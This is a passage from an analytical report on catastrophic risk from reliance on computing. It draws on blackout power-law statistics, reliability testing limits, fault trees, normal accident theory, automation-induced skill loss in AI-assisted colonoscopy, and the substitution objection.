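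Minkel (2008), in *The 2003 Northeast Blackout*, reports that the group found a fairly constant 12 or so blackouts a year affecting more than 50,000 customers. The 2009 paper gives about 12 a year for blackouts above 300 MW, and its 373 blackouts in 23 years come to about 16 a year. The difference hardly matters for the calculations below, which have much larger uncertainties.

The record is also incomplete. Most of 1998 is missing, and *Large Blackouts in North America* omits that year's great ice storm from its list of the 15 largest blackouts because NERC's entry gave no size for it. Omitting one very large blackout barely changes the total count, but it may affect an estimate of how large blackouts can get more than omitting dozens of small ones would.

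### How quickly blackouts get rarer with size

The sizes of large blackouts approximately follow a power law. Above some minimum size m, the chance that a blackout is larger than x is

P(S > x) = (x / m)^−a

Blackouts ten times as large are ten times as rare if the exponent a is 1, and about 32 times as rare if a is 1.5. Both declines are slow compared with those in the distributions engineers often use for reliability, in which very large events practically never happen. Hines and colleagues tried one of these, the Weibull distribution, but it failed to predict the largest blackouts. A power law fitted well, with an exponent of 1.2 (give or take 0.1) for blackouts above about 1,000 MW and 1.14 for those affecting more than 291,000 customers.

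Other researchers have found different exponents in nearly the same data. Carreras, Newman and Dobson (2016), in *North American blackout time series statistics and implications for blackout risk*, corrected the sizes of four of the largest western blackouts and analysed the eastern and western grids both separately and together. Their exponents range from 0.82 to 1.16, depending on the grid and on whether they measured size in megawatts or customers. For customers across North America they got 0.82, compared with 1.14 from Hines and colleagues and 1.3 from an earlier analysis by Clauset and colleagues. The analyses differ mainly in the years covered, the adjustment for population, and the blackout size at which the power law starts.

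The latest statistics come from local networks, which deliver power to homes and businesses. Ahmad and Dobson (2025), in *Logarithmic resilience risk metrics that address the huge variations in blackout cost*, grouped overlapping outages at five utilities in the US Northeast and Midwest into events and estimated what each event cost customers. The exponents ranged from 0.73 to 1.47. Ahmad and Dobson (2026), in *Quantifying resilience for distribution system customers with SALEDI*, measured customer minutes lost instead and found exponents from 0.71 to 1.44. In both analyses, the most urban network had the highest exponent, so its large events were the least extreme.

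A newer national source of outage data, EAGLE-I, covers almost every US county from 2014 to 2025. According to *Extracting resilience events from utility outage data based on overlapping times* (2025), it has only county totals, sampled every 15 minutes, with gaps in time and place.

### Averages that do not settle

The exponent determines whether an average size exists at all. For a above 1, the average of a power law is

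average = a × m / (a − 1)

The mean size is three times the minimum at a = 1.5, six times at a = 1.2 and eleven times at a = 1.1. It is infinite at a = 1 or below. At exactly 1, blackouts of 1 to 10 million customers are ten times as large as blackouts of 100,000 to 1 million and a tenth as frequent, so they add the same amount to the long-run total. Each further tenfold range adds that amount again, so the total grows without limit.

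On a real grid it does stop, because a blackout can't be larger than the grid. The average is then finite, but it depends heavily on the largest possible blackout, which nobody has observed. This is a serious problem for the formula H = N × r × C, because C is this kind of average.

Carreras and colleagues calculated how badly averages behave in practice. The western grid had 111 blackouts above 100 MW in 22 years, or about five a year. They used these to generate 200,000 artificial blackouts with the same spread of sizes, which averaged about 1,500 MW. When they took a single year's blackouts at a time, the year's average was below 1,000 MW in 66 percent of cases and within 500 MW of the true figure in only 15 percent. Ten-year averages came within 500 MW only slightly more than half the time. Most years therefore look safer than the long-run average, and a rare terrible year makes up the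 difference. (A similar spread of sizes may lie behind the yearly swings in ENISA's lost user hours.)

They also compared blackouts above 1,000 MW with those between 100 and 1,000 MW. If cost is proportional to the power lost, the larger blackouts have nearly three times the expected cost of the smaller ones. If larger blackouts also last longer, as Carreras and colleagues assume in their main estimate, the ratio is about twelve. Hines and colleagues found no significant link between size and duration, so the higher figure is doubtful. Even at the lower figure, most of the expected cost comes from the larger, rarer blackouts. When Carreras and colleagues added one imaginary blackout of the entire western grid to the data, their main estimate for large blackouts rose almost fivefold.

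Ahmad and Dobson get around the problem by averaging the logarithm of each event's size, which in effect averages its order of magnitude. About 200 large events are then enough to calculate their index to within about 10 percent, and most of the five utilities record that many in two to four years. They calculate that the same precision without the logarithm would take 18,000 to 370,000 large events if sizes follow a power law up to some maximum. At the rates these utilities recorded, that is roughly 450 to 5,000 years of data. The logarithmic index can show whether large blackouts are getting better or worse, but it can't replace C, because the harm to people comes from the actual hours without power, not their logarithm.

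### Extending the line

Suppose that 12 blackouts a year affect more than 50,000 customers and that the power law holds for all larger sizes. The expected number of blackouts per year that affect more than x customers is then 12 × (x / 50,000)^−a. A blackout that affects 5 million customers is 100 times as large as one that affects 50,000, and one that affects 50 million is 1,000 times as large.

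| Exponent a | Average interval between blackouts above 5 million customers | Above 50 million customers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.82 (Carreras and colleagues) | 4 years | 24 years |
| 1 | 8 years | 83 years |
| 1.14 (Hines and colleagues) | 16 years | 220 years |
| 1.3 (Clauset and colleagues) | 33 years | 660 years |
| 1.5 | 83 years | 2,600 years |

Three blackouts in the 23-year record affected more than 5 million customers: Quebec and New York in 1989, the western United States in 1996, and the Northeast in 2003. That is about one every eight years, which matches the prediction for a = 1. But with only three events, the true average interval could plausibly be anywhere from under 3 years to nearly 40. For blackouts affecting 50 million customers, more than three times as many as in 2003, the three published exponents give intervals from 24 to 660 years. The record contains no blackout that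 large to check them against.

If the exponent is wrong by d, the estimate is wrong by a factor of (x / m)^d, where m is the starting size and x is the target size. When the target is 1,000 times the starting size, an error of 0.1 in the exponent doubles or halves the estimate, and an error of 0.5 changes it by a factor of 32. Extrapolating further therefore requires a more precise exponent.

The table also starts too low. Hines and colleagues found that the power law fits poorly when applied to all blackouts affecting 50,000 or more customers. Measuring size in megawatts avoids this, because the law fits blackouts above about 1,000 MW, of which there were 5.3 a year. With an exponent of 1.2, a blackout as large as the one in 2003 is expected about every 25 years, the same figure that Hines gave Minkel. Changing the exponent by 0.1, its margin of error, gives 16 or 37 years. This estimate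 is good enough for planning, but it is for a size of blackout that has already occurred.

Extrapolating further, Hines and colleagues calculate that the worst blackout in a century would interrupt 186,000 MW, about a quarter of peak US demand in 2000. Changing the power law's exponent to 1.1 raises the estimate to about 300,000 MW, while 1.3 lowers it to about 125,000 MW. Carreras and colleagues point out that neither the eastern nor the western grid has ever gone down completely or almost completely, so the data cannot show whether the largest blackouts follow the power law or are rarer or more common than it predicts.

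The researchers who extrapolate know this. Ahmad and Dobson consider it unlikely that the costliest blackout has already happened, and *Measuring outage resilience in a distribution system with the number of outages* (2026) argues that approximating the risk beyond the largest observed event is better than ignoring it. They are probably right for a utility deciding how much to spend on storm protection, because ignoring that risk amounts to assuming it is zero. But an estimate that could be wrong by a factor of 30 can't show whether the risk is rising by a few percent a year, which is what the scaling view and the constant-risk view disagree about.

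A larger gap remains between blackouts and catastrophes. According to Minkel, the 2003 blackout left 50 million people without power for up to two days, contributed to at least 11 deaths and cost an estimated $6 billion. A million deaths is about 90,000 times that toll, and no blackout can affect 90,000 times as many people. A blackout could kill a million people only if it lasted far longer or took down other vital services. The distribution of how many customers lose power doesn't measure how long blackouts last or whether other services fail with them.

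### Two explanations of the power law

Whether this applies to computing depends on why blackouts follow a power law. One explanation is self-organized criticality, in which a system drifts by itself towards a state where small disturbances can grow to any size.

Cascading power failures illustrate that point. When one power line fails, its current moves to other lines and may overload them. Let b be the average number of further lines that each failed line brings down. If b is well below 1, cascades die out and very large ones are extremely rare. If b is 1, the critical point, cascade sizes follow a power law. If b is above 1, most cascades still stop early, but some run through much of the network. Carreras and colleagues have argued that growing demand and repairs after blackouts keep grids near the critical point. Kornbluth, Cwilich and colleagues (2020) suggest in *Distribution of blackouts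 in the power grid and the Motter and Lai* that companies accept a b just under 1 because they want to avoid catastrophic blackouts but also want to save money on infrastructure.

Nesti, Sloothaak and Zwart (2020), in *Emergence of scale-free blackout sizes in power grids*, give a simpler explanation, in which blackout sizes follow a power law because city populations do, with a few giant cities and many small towns. In their model, a line fails, other lines overload, and the grid breaks into separate islands. An island that cannot generate enough power has to cut off some customers. The shortage is proportional to the island's population, most of which may live in its largest city. The size of a very large blackout therefore depends mainly on which city it hits, and the distribution of blackout sizes has the same exponent as that of city sizes. When the researchers replaced the realistic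 city sizes in their simulations with more even ones, the power law in blackout sizes disappeared.

Their evidence is suggestive but incomplete. In US data, the exponents for cities and blackouts are similar. But their model of the German grid, with fewer than 600 nodes, was too small to produce a power law, so they could check only for a related sign. They found that most simulated blackouts involved a single break in the network rather than a long series of small losses. They also object that the simplest critical cascade has an exponent of 0.5, while the data indicate a finite average and thus an exponent above 1. But one of the two papers they cite for this is by Carreras and colleagues, whose exponents for customers are all below 1. Those exponents are still well above 0.5, so the objection is still partly valid.

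Critics have also challenged self-organized criticality over the timing of blackouts. In *Blackouts, risk, and fat-tailed distributions*, Weron and Simonsen found more long gaps between blackouts than they thought the theory allowed. Carreras and colleagues replied that the gaps depend on what triggers blackouts, not on how they spread, and that random triggers at a slowly changing rate fit the data. In *Revisiting and modeling power-law distributions in empirical outage data of power systems* (2023), Hartmann, Deng and colleagues reviewed these and other explanations and concluded that the origin of the power laws remains unsettled. Several causes may contribute at once.

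The two explanations have different implications for computing. If power grids organize themselves near a critical point, cloud services may too, because their owners also pay for spare capacity and have reasons to use it. Microsoft's outage in November 2026 had some features of an overload cascade, with each frozen server passing its traffic to the next. Under this explanation, better equipment lowers the risk of huge failures only if operators keep the extra safety margin instead of using it to carry more load.

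If the power law comes from the sizes of cities, the equivalent in computing is the sizes of providers. The worst failures would hit the provider with the most customers, and the exponent would depend on how unevenly customers are divided among providers. Engineers could make failures less frequent without changing the exponent. Nesti and colleagues think grid upgrades would reduce the likelihood of big blackouts only modestly, and that it may be more effective to help people get through one, for example with local generators and storage. In computing, this would mean fallbacks, or more and smaller providers.

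Under either explanation, the exponent for blackouts does not apply to computing. There may not even be a trend to extrapolate from small failures to large ones. In many of the grid simulations by Kornbluth and colleagues, failures were either very small or very large, with almost nothing in between. A long record of small failures from such a system would contain no sign of the large ones. Faster cascades did more damage in two of their models, where the largest blackouts typically took out about 40 percent of lines when all overloaded lines failed at once, compared with 6 percent when lines failed one at a time. Neither explanation covers software faults that reach many machines without a cascade, as the CrowdStrike update did in 2024.

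### What a clean record proves

Computing has at least one clear fact in its favour, which is that it has never caused a catastrophe. To see how much this proves, let p be the yearly probability of one. The chance of n years without any is (1 − p)^n. If p were so high that this chance was under 5 percent, the clean record would be a surprising piece of luck. Setting (1 − p)^n = 0.05 and solving for p gives

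p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

After n years without a catastrophe, we can say with 95 percent confidence that the yearly probability is below about 3/n. If computing could have caused a catastrophe for the past 75 years, the limit is 4 percent a year. At that rate, a catastrophe within the next century would be almost certain. But 4 percent is only the highest probability consistent with the record, and the true one may be thousands of times lower. Lowering the limit to the 0.2 percent used as an example in section 1 would take a total of 1,500 years without a catastrophe.

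The calculation also assumes that the probability was the same every year. Suppose instead that it is proportional to reliance and that reliance doubles every ten years. Then a year from a decade ago counts as half a year at today's risk, and a year from two decades ago counts as a quarter. All 75 years together equal only about 14 years at today's risk, and the limit rises to about 19 percent a year. The 75 years count in full only if risk has stayed constant, so a defender of that view can't use them as evidence for it.

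### Testing critical software

Engineers have the same problem on a smaller scale when they certify software that must almost never fail. A common target for the most dangerous failures in airliners is fewer than one per billion flight hours. In 1993, two papers independently argued that no feasible amount of testing can show that software meets such a target.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued that testing cannot establish the very low failure rates such software requires. By the 3/n limit, applied to hours instead of years, showing a rate below one failure per billion hours would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one machine. A fleet of 10,000 aircraft flying ten hours a day would need about 80 years, and passengers would be relying on the software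 the whole time.

Butler and Finelli also examined two ways around this. The first is to fix each fault found in testing and project the improvement forward, but projecting requires data on very rare failures, which take just as long to observe as in ordinary testing. The second is to have several teams write separate versions of a program, so that the others can outvote one that fails. If two versions each failed independently once in 100,000 hours, both would fail in the same hour only once in ten billion hours. But separate teams may make mistakes on the same difficult inputs, and showing that they don't would take as much testing as showing that the combined system is reliable.

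Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini approached the question through degrees of belief in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. Suppose that someone knows almost nothing about a program's failure rate and then sees it run for t hours without failing. Under a standard way of representing that ignorance, the chance that it runs for another s hours without failing is

t / (t + s)

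If a system has run for 10,000 hours without failure, it has an even chance of running for another 10,000 without failure, and about a 1 in 100,000 chance of running for a billion. To be confident that it will last a billion hours, a person must either watch it run for several billion without failure or have been nearly convinced at the start. Littlewood and Strigini examined possible grounds for such a strong initial belief, including careful design methods, experience with similar products and mathematical proof. They concluded that these can support some confidence, but not as much as designers claimed.

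Neither paper shows that critical software is unreliable. A program may well fail only once in a billion hours, even if no one can demonstrate it. Tests also have to resemble real use, and Microsoft's load tests before its 2026 outage did not.

The constant-risk view can claim less about rare failures, because each time a failure rate halves, confirming the new rate takes twice as much observation. Uptime's surveys can track outages that data centre operators have every few years. Claims about the rates of rarer and more dangerous failures depend more on judgment about design.

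### Near misses and fault trees

But a catastrophe usually requires several failures, and each happens on its own much more often than they all happen together. The 2003 blackout began when a power line in Ohio sagged into a tree, which is a routine fault. An alarm that should have alerted the operators failed, and three more lines sagged into trees over the next hour and a half before the cascade began. An engineer could have estimated how often lines touch trees and how often alarms fail before the blackout cut power to 50 million people.

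A fault tree organizes such estimates. It starts from the unwanted event and works backwards through the combinations of failures that could produce it, with a probability for each. Near misses, in which only some of those failures occurred, help to estimate these probabilities. If a dangerous fault happens ten times a year and each of three safeguards fails one time in ten, an accident would be expected about once in 100 years. A few decades of records can be enough to estimate the fault and safeguard failure rates fairly well, whereas estimating the accident rate directly would take many centuries.

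Near misses can also prompt fixes that reduce the risk they reveal. After the winter storms of early 2026, US regulators and NERC found no significant disruptions in the electricity or gas systems, which they credited partly to the use of recommendations from reviews of earlier storms. But NERC's chief executive, Jim Robb, said that several problems had brought the system "close to the edge" (T&D World, *FERC, NERC Review Finds Bulk-Power System Improvements During Winter 2026 Arctic Cold*, 2026). That winter is evidence that control had improved and that little margin remained, neither of which a count of blackouts would have shown.

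Fault trees have two well-known weaknesses. They contain only the paths that somebody thought of, and they multiply the probabilities of failures that may not be independent. If two safeguards each fail one time in 100, and their failures are independent, both will fail together one time in 10,000. But if a tenth of the first one's failures have a cause that also disables the second, both will fail together at least one time in 1,000. The FAA's failure in November 2026 illustrates both weaknesses, because the flood travelled over the backup line, which a fault tree would normally count as a safeguard.

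Near misses also become scarcer closer to catastrophe, where they would be most useful. The section 1 example assumes 20 serious failures a year and four steps that each have a one in ten chance. Over 20 years, about 40 failures would get past the first step and four would get past the second. The chance that at least one would get past the third is about one in three. Records of near misses could therefore give a good estimate for the first step and a rough one for the second. The last two steps reduce q by a factor of 100 in this example, and the evidence for them has to come from somewhere other than the history of computing failures.

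## The argument that reliance creates risk

There is no record of the last steps from a computing failure to a catastrophe, so the view that the danger from AI grows with reliance on computing must rest largely on an argument about how reliance and failure affect each other. Dan Geer has published an unusually explicit version of this argument several times since 2012, in nearly the same words.

### Geer's premises

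Geer was writing about the internet, but the reasoning applies to any computing system that many people share. It has seven steps:

1. Risk comes from dependence.
2. Dependence passes from each person or company to the next, so nobody can estimate how much society as a whole depends on the system.
3. People underestimate what they cannot estimate.
4. They therefore secure the system only for the short run.
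5. Their fixes make known failures rarer, so the gaps between failures grow longer.
6. People take the long gaps to mean that the system is safe.
7. Because they think it is safe, they depend on it more, and the cycle repeats.

Geer concludes that societies should limit their dependence by keeping manual ways of doing things in use.

The claim that risk comes from dependence is the only part of the argument that is a definition. In The Cipher Brief's *An Exclusive Chat with Cyber Legend Dan Geer*, Geer says that people are at risk only from things they depend on, and adds that they can depend on peace. If dependence is that broad, the victim of a bombing depended on not being bombed, and no event could prove the claim wrong. If reliance covers only functions that stop or go wrong when a system fails, the claim is false as a general rule, because a runaway truck can kill a pedestrian who has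 never relied on trucks.

Geer also turns the definition into a factual claim, which he states in versions of different strength. In *A Rubicon*, he writes that total risk always increases as total dependence increases. *It Is Time to Act* (Geer 2024), written a week after the CrowdStrike outage, makes risk proportional to dependence. In the formula H = N × r × C, that is true only if r × C stays the same as N grows. His earlier remark that each new dependence makes the downside larger implies that harm grows faster than reliance. The scaling view needs only the weakest version, that risk always increases, but even that is false if the failure rate falls fast enough. The constant-risk view says it does, so Geer's opening premise assumes the point in dispute, and his later premises have to supply the evidence.

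The best supported of these claims is that nobody can estimate shared dependence. Geer compares the internet with television. A person without a television loses nothing when broadcasts stop, even if all the neighbours watch, but a person who never goes online still buys petrol and nails from shops that need the internet to restock. Schneier on Security's *The CrowdStrike Outage and Market-Driven Brittleness* adds that outsourcing hides such links, which gives companies a false sense of security.

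People who cannot measure their dependence on computers can overestimate it as well as underestimate it, at least once that dependence is widely known. Before 2000, many feared that computers unable to handle the new date would bring down one system after another. Some cash machines, credit card systems and power plants did fail, but the failures stayed isolated. The sociologist Charles Perrow, who had worried about this himself, concluded in the encyclopedia article *Accidents, Normal* that the world was less tightly connected than many had thought. The episode is not a clean test, because programmers had also spent years fixing the fault.

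Geer offers little evidence that people secure systems only for the short run, and the long decline in airline accidents is a counterexample. The Uptime Institute's surveys are consistent with the claim that fixes make known failures rarer. A long gap between failures is evidence that the kind people used to see has become less frequent, so they are partly right to feel safer. But they are wrong to assume the same about much larger failures, which may not have had time to occur.

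Whether the cycle runs away depends on its strength, for which Geer gives no figure. Suppose a society increases its dependence by 10 units, and the resulting quiet years persuade it to add another 5, then 2.5, and so on. The additions sum to 20 units and the growth stops. It continues without limit only if each round adds at least as much as the one before. (Reliance can of course also grow because computers are cheap and useful, which has nothing to do with how safe people feel.)

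As evidence that total risk is rising, Geer cites the Index of Cyber Security, a survey of security managers that he runs with a colleague. The managers are well placed to judge risk, so their beliefs are some evidence, but the survey doesn't measure harm.

### Normal accidents

Unlike Geer's argument, which is about what people believe, Perrow's is about how systems are built. Perrow developed normal accident theory after the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The theory rests on two properties, and a system can have either one without the other.

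A system has interactive complexity if its parts can affect one another in ways that its designers did not plan and its operators cannot easily see. In a chemical plant that uses waste heat from one stage to warm another, a fault in either stage can unexpectedly disturb the other. An assembly line is much simpler, because a failure in the middle stops only the work after it.

A system is tightly coupled if it has little slack and few substitutes, so one failure quickly affects other parts. A dam is tightly coupled but not complex, because its failures are easy to understand even when they can't be stopped. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because a colleague can cover for an absent teacher and most mistakes can be fixed a week later.

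Perrow argued that accidents are unavoidable in systems with both properties. Every part can fail, so designers add safeguards against the failures they foresee. Sooner or later, two or more small failures combine in a way nobody foresaw and get past the safeguards. Operators don't understand what is happening, and tight coupling spreads the damage before they can work it out.

The Three Mile Island accident involved four failures. Three had happened before, and the fourth was in a newly installed safety device. Operators could have handled any one easily. Together, the failures produced instrument readings that were correct but misleading, and the operators followed their training and cut back the emergency cooling water, which made the accident worse. More than half the core melted. All of it might have melted if someone who arrived about two hours into the accident had not seen what was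 wrong.

Microsoft's outage in November 2026 similarly involved a dormant defect combined with a routine transfer of traffic and an unrelated loss of capacity.

Safeguards can cause accidents, because each is another part that can fail or interact with the rest. In 1966, a piece of zirconium that had been added to the Fermi reactor in Michigan for extra safety broke off and blocked the coolant. Part of the core melted. Perrow, in *Normal Accidents*, also points to Chernobyl, where tests of a new safety system helped cause the meltdown.

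A safeguard can cause more accidents than it prevents if the system is already very safe. Suppose a fault would cause an accident once in 100 years. A new device prevents nine out of ten of these accidents but causes one of its own every 1,000 years. Accidents fall from ten to two per 1,000 years, so the device is worth having. But if the fault would cause an accident only once in 10,000 years, the same device raises the total from 0.1 to about 1 per 1,000 years. The safer a system already is, the more reliable any further safeguard has to be. Reducing risk by adding safeguards therefore gets harder as systems become safer, which is a problem for any view that depends on control continuing to improve.

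Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, accept most of this but reject Perrow's pessimism. They object that he considers only one engineering remedy, redundancy (backups and duplicate parts), which they rate among the least effective and most expensive. Engineers can also make a system simpler by replacing a dangerous material with a harmless one, removing unnecessary connections, or shaping plugs so that nobody can wire them wrongly. They don't have to foresee every accident, since lifeboats can save passengers whatever sinks the ship. Dulac and colleagues say air traffic control is safe because its designers divided the sky into sectors that barely interact and kept aircraft far enough apart to leave time to correct mistakes.

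This objection seems right, and Perrow conceded much of it. He wrote that almost all systems that began as complex and tightly coupled have become less so. The theory thus predicts unavoidable accidents only where owners keep the complexity and the coupling, usually because both save money. Cloud providers have strong financial reasons to keep both.

Perrow calls an accident "normal" because it follows from the system's structure, not because it happens often, and he gives no rate for such accidents. He counted most accidents as ordinary failures of parts or people, including Chernobyl and the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal, India, which killed between 4,000 and 10,000 people.

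He took Bhopal as evidence that catastrophes are hard to produce. Hundreds of chemical plants could have caused a similar disaster over several decades, but only one did. The US government counted 17 releases in 20 years that had the same potential, and in each case something else was missing, such as the wind direction or a crowd nearby. In the terms used earlier, normal accident theory is a reason to think that F, the number of serious failures, will never reach zero. It says little about q, the chance that one of them becomes a catastrophe, and Perrow's own examples suggest that q is well below one. (They can't show that it is tiny. With no disaster in 17 releases, a chance as high as 16 percent per release would still be consistent with the record.)

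### How fallbacks are lost

Reliance can increase q by removing the other ways of doing a job, sometimes because an organization closes the old channel. Geer wanted to send signed letters to Fidelity, the investment company that held his retirement account, but it accepted instructions only online or by phone. A company that stops accepting paper saves money every day and notices the loss only during an outage. Geer writes that manual methods rarely share a cause of failure, while software methods usually do. He also argues that the manual methods still in use are already paid for, and that rebuilding them once they are gone would cost more than any country could raise.

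Even if paper forms are still available, people may have forgotten how to use them. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) studied operators who monitor automated industrial plants and take control when something goes wrong. An experienced operator moves a process to a new setting with a few well-timed actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and has to correct repeatedly. This skill fades without practice, so an experienced operator who has only monitored the process for years may perform like an inexperienced one.

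Operators also lose their knowledge of the plant, because people remember best what they often use. An operator who was not already running the process also lacks a sense of its current state. Some manual operators came in 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get that sense, but there is rarely time for this in an emergency. The operator is also needed just when the plant is behaving strangely, and handling that takes more skill than running it normally.

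People are also bad at noticing when to step in. Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when little was happening on it. Alarms can be used for monitoring instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarms fail. Automatic control can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can.

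Bainbridge noted a concern that early automated plants depended on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would not have those skills. Geer thinks this happened at Beth Israel in 2002. He writes that during the four days when the hospital worked on paper, doctors and laboratory staff over 50 could cope but most of the others could not. He gives no numbers, so this is an anecdote, though it fits Kilbridge's report that many interns had never written a paper order. If Geer is right, the hospital got through the outage with skills it had not deliberately preserved, and most of the people who had them, now at least 74, have presumably retired.

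Aviation has been through the same change. Geer quotes the writer William Langewiesche, who described a spiral in which poor flying leads to automation, which makes pilots worse at flying and leads to more automation. Yet Perrow points out that the accident rate in civil aviation has fallen. Passengers can become safer even as pilots lose some skill, as long as the automation prevents more accidents than the lost skill causes.

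### Measured skill loss with AI assistance

The best recent measurements come from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. AI software can mark possible growths on the screen during the exam, so researchers can compare how many growths the same doctors find with the software, without it, and after a period of using it.

A 2025 multicentre observational study by Budzyn and colleagues compared examinations that experienced doctors did without AI before and after they began to use it routinely. According to Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, the share of examinations that found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent, a drop of about a fifth. Sánchez classes this as a signal rather than a demonstrated effect, because something else, such as the mix of patients, may have changed at the same time.

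A newer trial found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations at three Norwegian clinics. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted examinations that found at least one growth of 5 millimetres or more.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
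|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the inexperienced doctors improved by a statistically significant amount while using AI. In a model that adjusted for which doctor did each examination, their results after using AI were almost the same as before.

This is weaker evidence against skill loss than it looks. For the experienced doctors, the trial's margin of error is consistent with a fall from 28 percent to about 23 percent, nearly as large as the fall Budzyn and colleagues found using a different measure. Three of the inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. All the doctors went through the phases in the same order over many months, so ordinary learning could have hidden a loss of skill.

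The two studies also tested different situations. In the Norwegian trial, the software had been permanently removed and doctors had time to adjust. Budzyn and colleagues studied unassisted examinations by doctors who were still using AI for others. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that skill may dip during use and recover after removal. If so, the study by Budzyn and colleagues is the better guide to a short outage, when people have been using the system until it fails, and the Norwegian trial to a loss lasting months.

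Pedersen and colleagues, however, describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which doctors' unassisted detection rates did not decline after AI arrived. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) looked back at six doctors' independent work and found better quality after training with AI than after conventional training. The sample is very small, but the finding goes against Bainbridge's fear about later generations, at least for a tool that shows trainees what to look for. Software that does the whole job and leaves people to supervise would give them much less practice.

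### The vulnerability paradox

Planners of power and water supplies call the combined effect of these losses the vulnerability paradox. The rarer interruptions are, the less prepared people are for them, and the more harm each one does. A household that loses power every week owns candles and perhaps a generator, while one that has not lost power for ten years may not know where its torch is. Bainbridge similarly thought that the most successful automated plants, which rarely need an operator to step in, might need the greatest investment in training.

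The paradox can be added to the formula for expected harm. Suppose that the harm per failure increases as the failure rate r falls:

C ∝ r^−k

If k is 0, preparation doesn't depend on how often failures happen. If k is 0.5, halving the failure rate makes each failure about 41 percent worse, so expected harm falls to 71 percent of its old level instead of 50 percent. If k is 1, the two effects cancel and greater reliability leaves expected harm unchanged. If k is above 1, greater reliability increases expected harm.

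Combining this with the earlier assumption that harm per failure also grows with reliance as N^g gives

H ∝ N^(1+g) × r^(1−k)

When reliance doubles, the failure rate must fall to 2^−((1+g)/(1−k)) times its old level to keep expected harm constant, provided k is below 1.

| | k = 0 | k = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| g = 0 | 50% | 25% |
| g = 0.5 | 35% | 12.5% |

A moderate paradox therefore greatly increases the reliability needed to keep risk constant. If both effects are 0.5, systems must become eight times as reliable each time reliance doubles.

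The values of k here are only illustrations, and measuring it would require comparing similar users with different histories of outages. The value of k can also vary for the same technology, because people lose skills through lack of practice and outages are only one way to practise. Bainbridge suggested that operators run the plant by hand for a short time in every shift, or train on simulators where that is impossible. Simulators can't reproduce faults that nobody has thought of, but they can teach general ways of dealing with unfamiliar ones. A hospital that works on paper one afternoon a month, for example, could have a low k even with a reliable system.

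### The substitution objection

The strongest objection to the scaling view is that the argument so far includes only the harm from computer failures. Computers replace people, paper and machines that also fail, often more frequently, so a fair comparison would subtract the harm those failures would have caused.

Conventional medical diagnosis already does a great deal of harm. Sánchez cites estimates that diagnostic errors affect about 12 million adult outpatients a year in the United States, and that about 795,000 people a year die or are permanently disabled from them. No outage described in this report harmed nearly as many people. In a Swedish trial with nearly 106,000 women, AI-supported breast screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading by two doctors, and it reduced the work of reading the scans by 44 percent.

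The colonoscopy figures allow a rough comparison of gain and loss. Sánchez describes a randomized trial of 685 patients in which AI raised adenoma detection from 40.4 to 54.8 percent, a gain of 14.4 points. Suppose doctors who use AI lose 6 points whenever they work without it, as in the 2025 study. They still find more adenomas on average if the software is available more than 29 percent of the time (6 / 20.4), and most hospital software is available far more often than that. But the calculation combines results from different doctors and patients. The experienced doctors in Norway gained nothing from AI, so for them no gain would offset any loss of skill.

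Substitution can still make the largest failures worse. For example, 1,000 clinics might each handle prescriptions on paper, with each clinic's process going wrong once a year and harming 10 patients. The clinics then move to one shared computer system that fails once in ten years on average. Each failure stops all the clinics at once and harms 50 patients at each, because staff are out of practice and no neighbouring clinic can help.

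| | Paper at each clinic | Shared computer system |
|---|---|---|
| Failures a year | 1,000 | 0.1 |
| Patients harmed per failure | 10 | 50,000 |
| Average harmed per year | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| Harmed in a typical year | About 10,000 | 0 |
| Harmed in the worst year of a typical decade | About 10,500 | 50,000 |

The shared system halves the average harm, and it would still be an improvement on average if each failure harmed fewer than 100,000 patients. Someone who cares only about total harm should prefer it. But its worst event is 5,000 times as large as any single failure under the paper system. That matters if harm on that scale has further effects, for instance because ambulances and hospitals can treat 10,000 extra patients over a year but not 50,000 in a week. The substitution objection therefore holds only for failures too small to have such effects, since the average does not describe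 the danger of larger ones.

The same can happen when failures vary in size. Suppose computing cuts the number of failures from 100 to 10 a year, but shared systems let failures spread further, so the exponent of the power law describing their sizes drops from 1.5 to 1.2. The average failure doubles in size, but expected harm still falls by 80 percent.

| Size compared with the smallest failure | Average interval before | Average interval after |
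|---|---|---|
| 100 times or more | 10 years | 25 years |
| 10,000 times or more | 10,000 years | 6,300 years |
| 1,000,000 times or more | 10 million years | 1.6 million years |

Failures more than about 2,000 times the smallest size become more common, and smaller ones become rarer. Records from any one century would very probably show only improvement, and Geer expects people in that situation to conclude that they are safe. A rising risk of catastrophe can also remain extremely small, since even the higher rate in this example is less than one in a million per year.

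Replacing older methods with computing can also reduce the harm from the largest disasters. Perrow compares two dam failures. Nobody warned the people below the Vaiont dam in Italy, and 3,000 died. People below the Teton dam in the United States had a few hours' warning, and only a few died. Forecasts and warnings now depend heavily on computers and telecom networks. Where the old way of working had its own rare disasters, and computing helps people foresee or escape them, relying on computing may lower the risk of catastrophe as well as the average harm.

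Geer's most striking example is the potato in Ireland. It grew so well that the population doubled within sixty years of its introduction, and by the start of the famine in the 1840s most Irish people lived on potatoes and milk alone. When blight destroyed the crop year after year, about a million people died, which meets the definition of a catastrophe used here. But the famine differs from most computing failures so far, which have lasted hours or days and left people with some other way to manage. People can't go without food for long, and the Irish poor had nothing else to eat.

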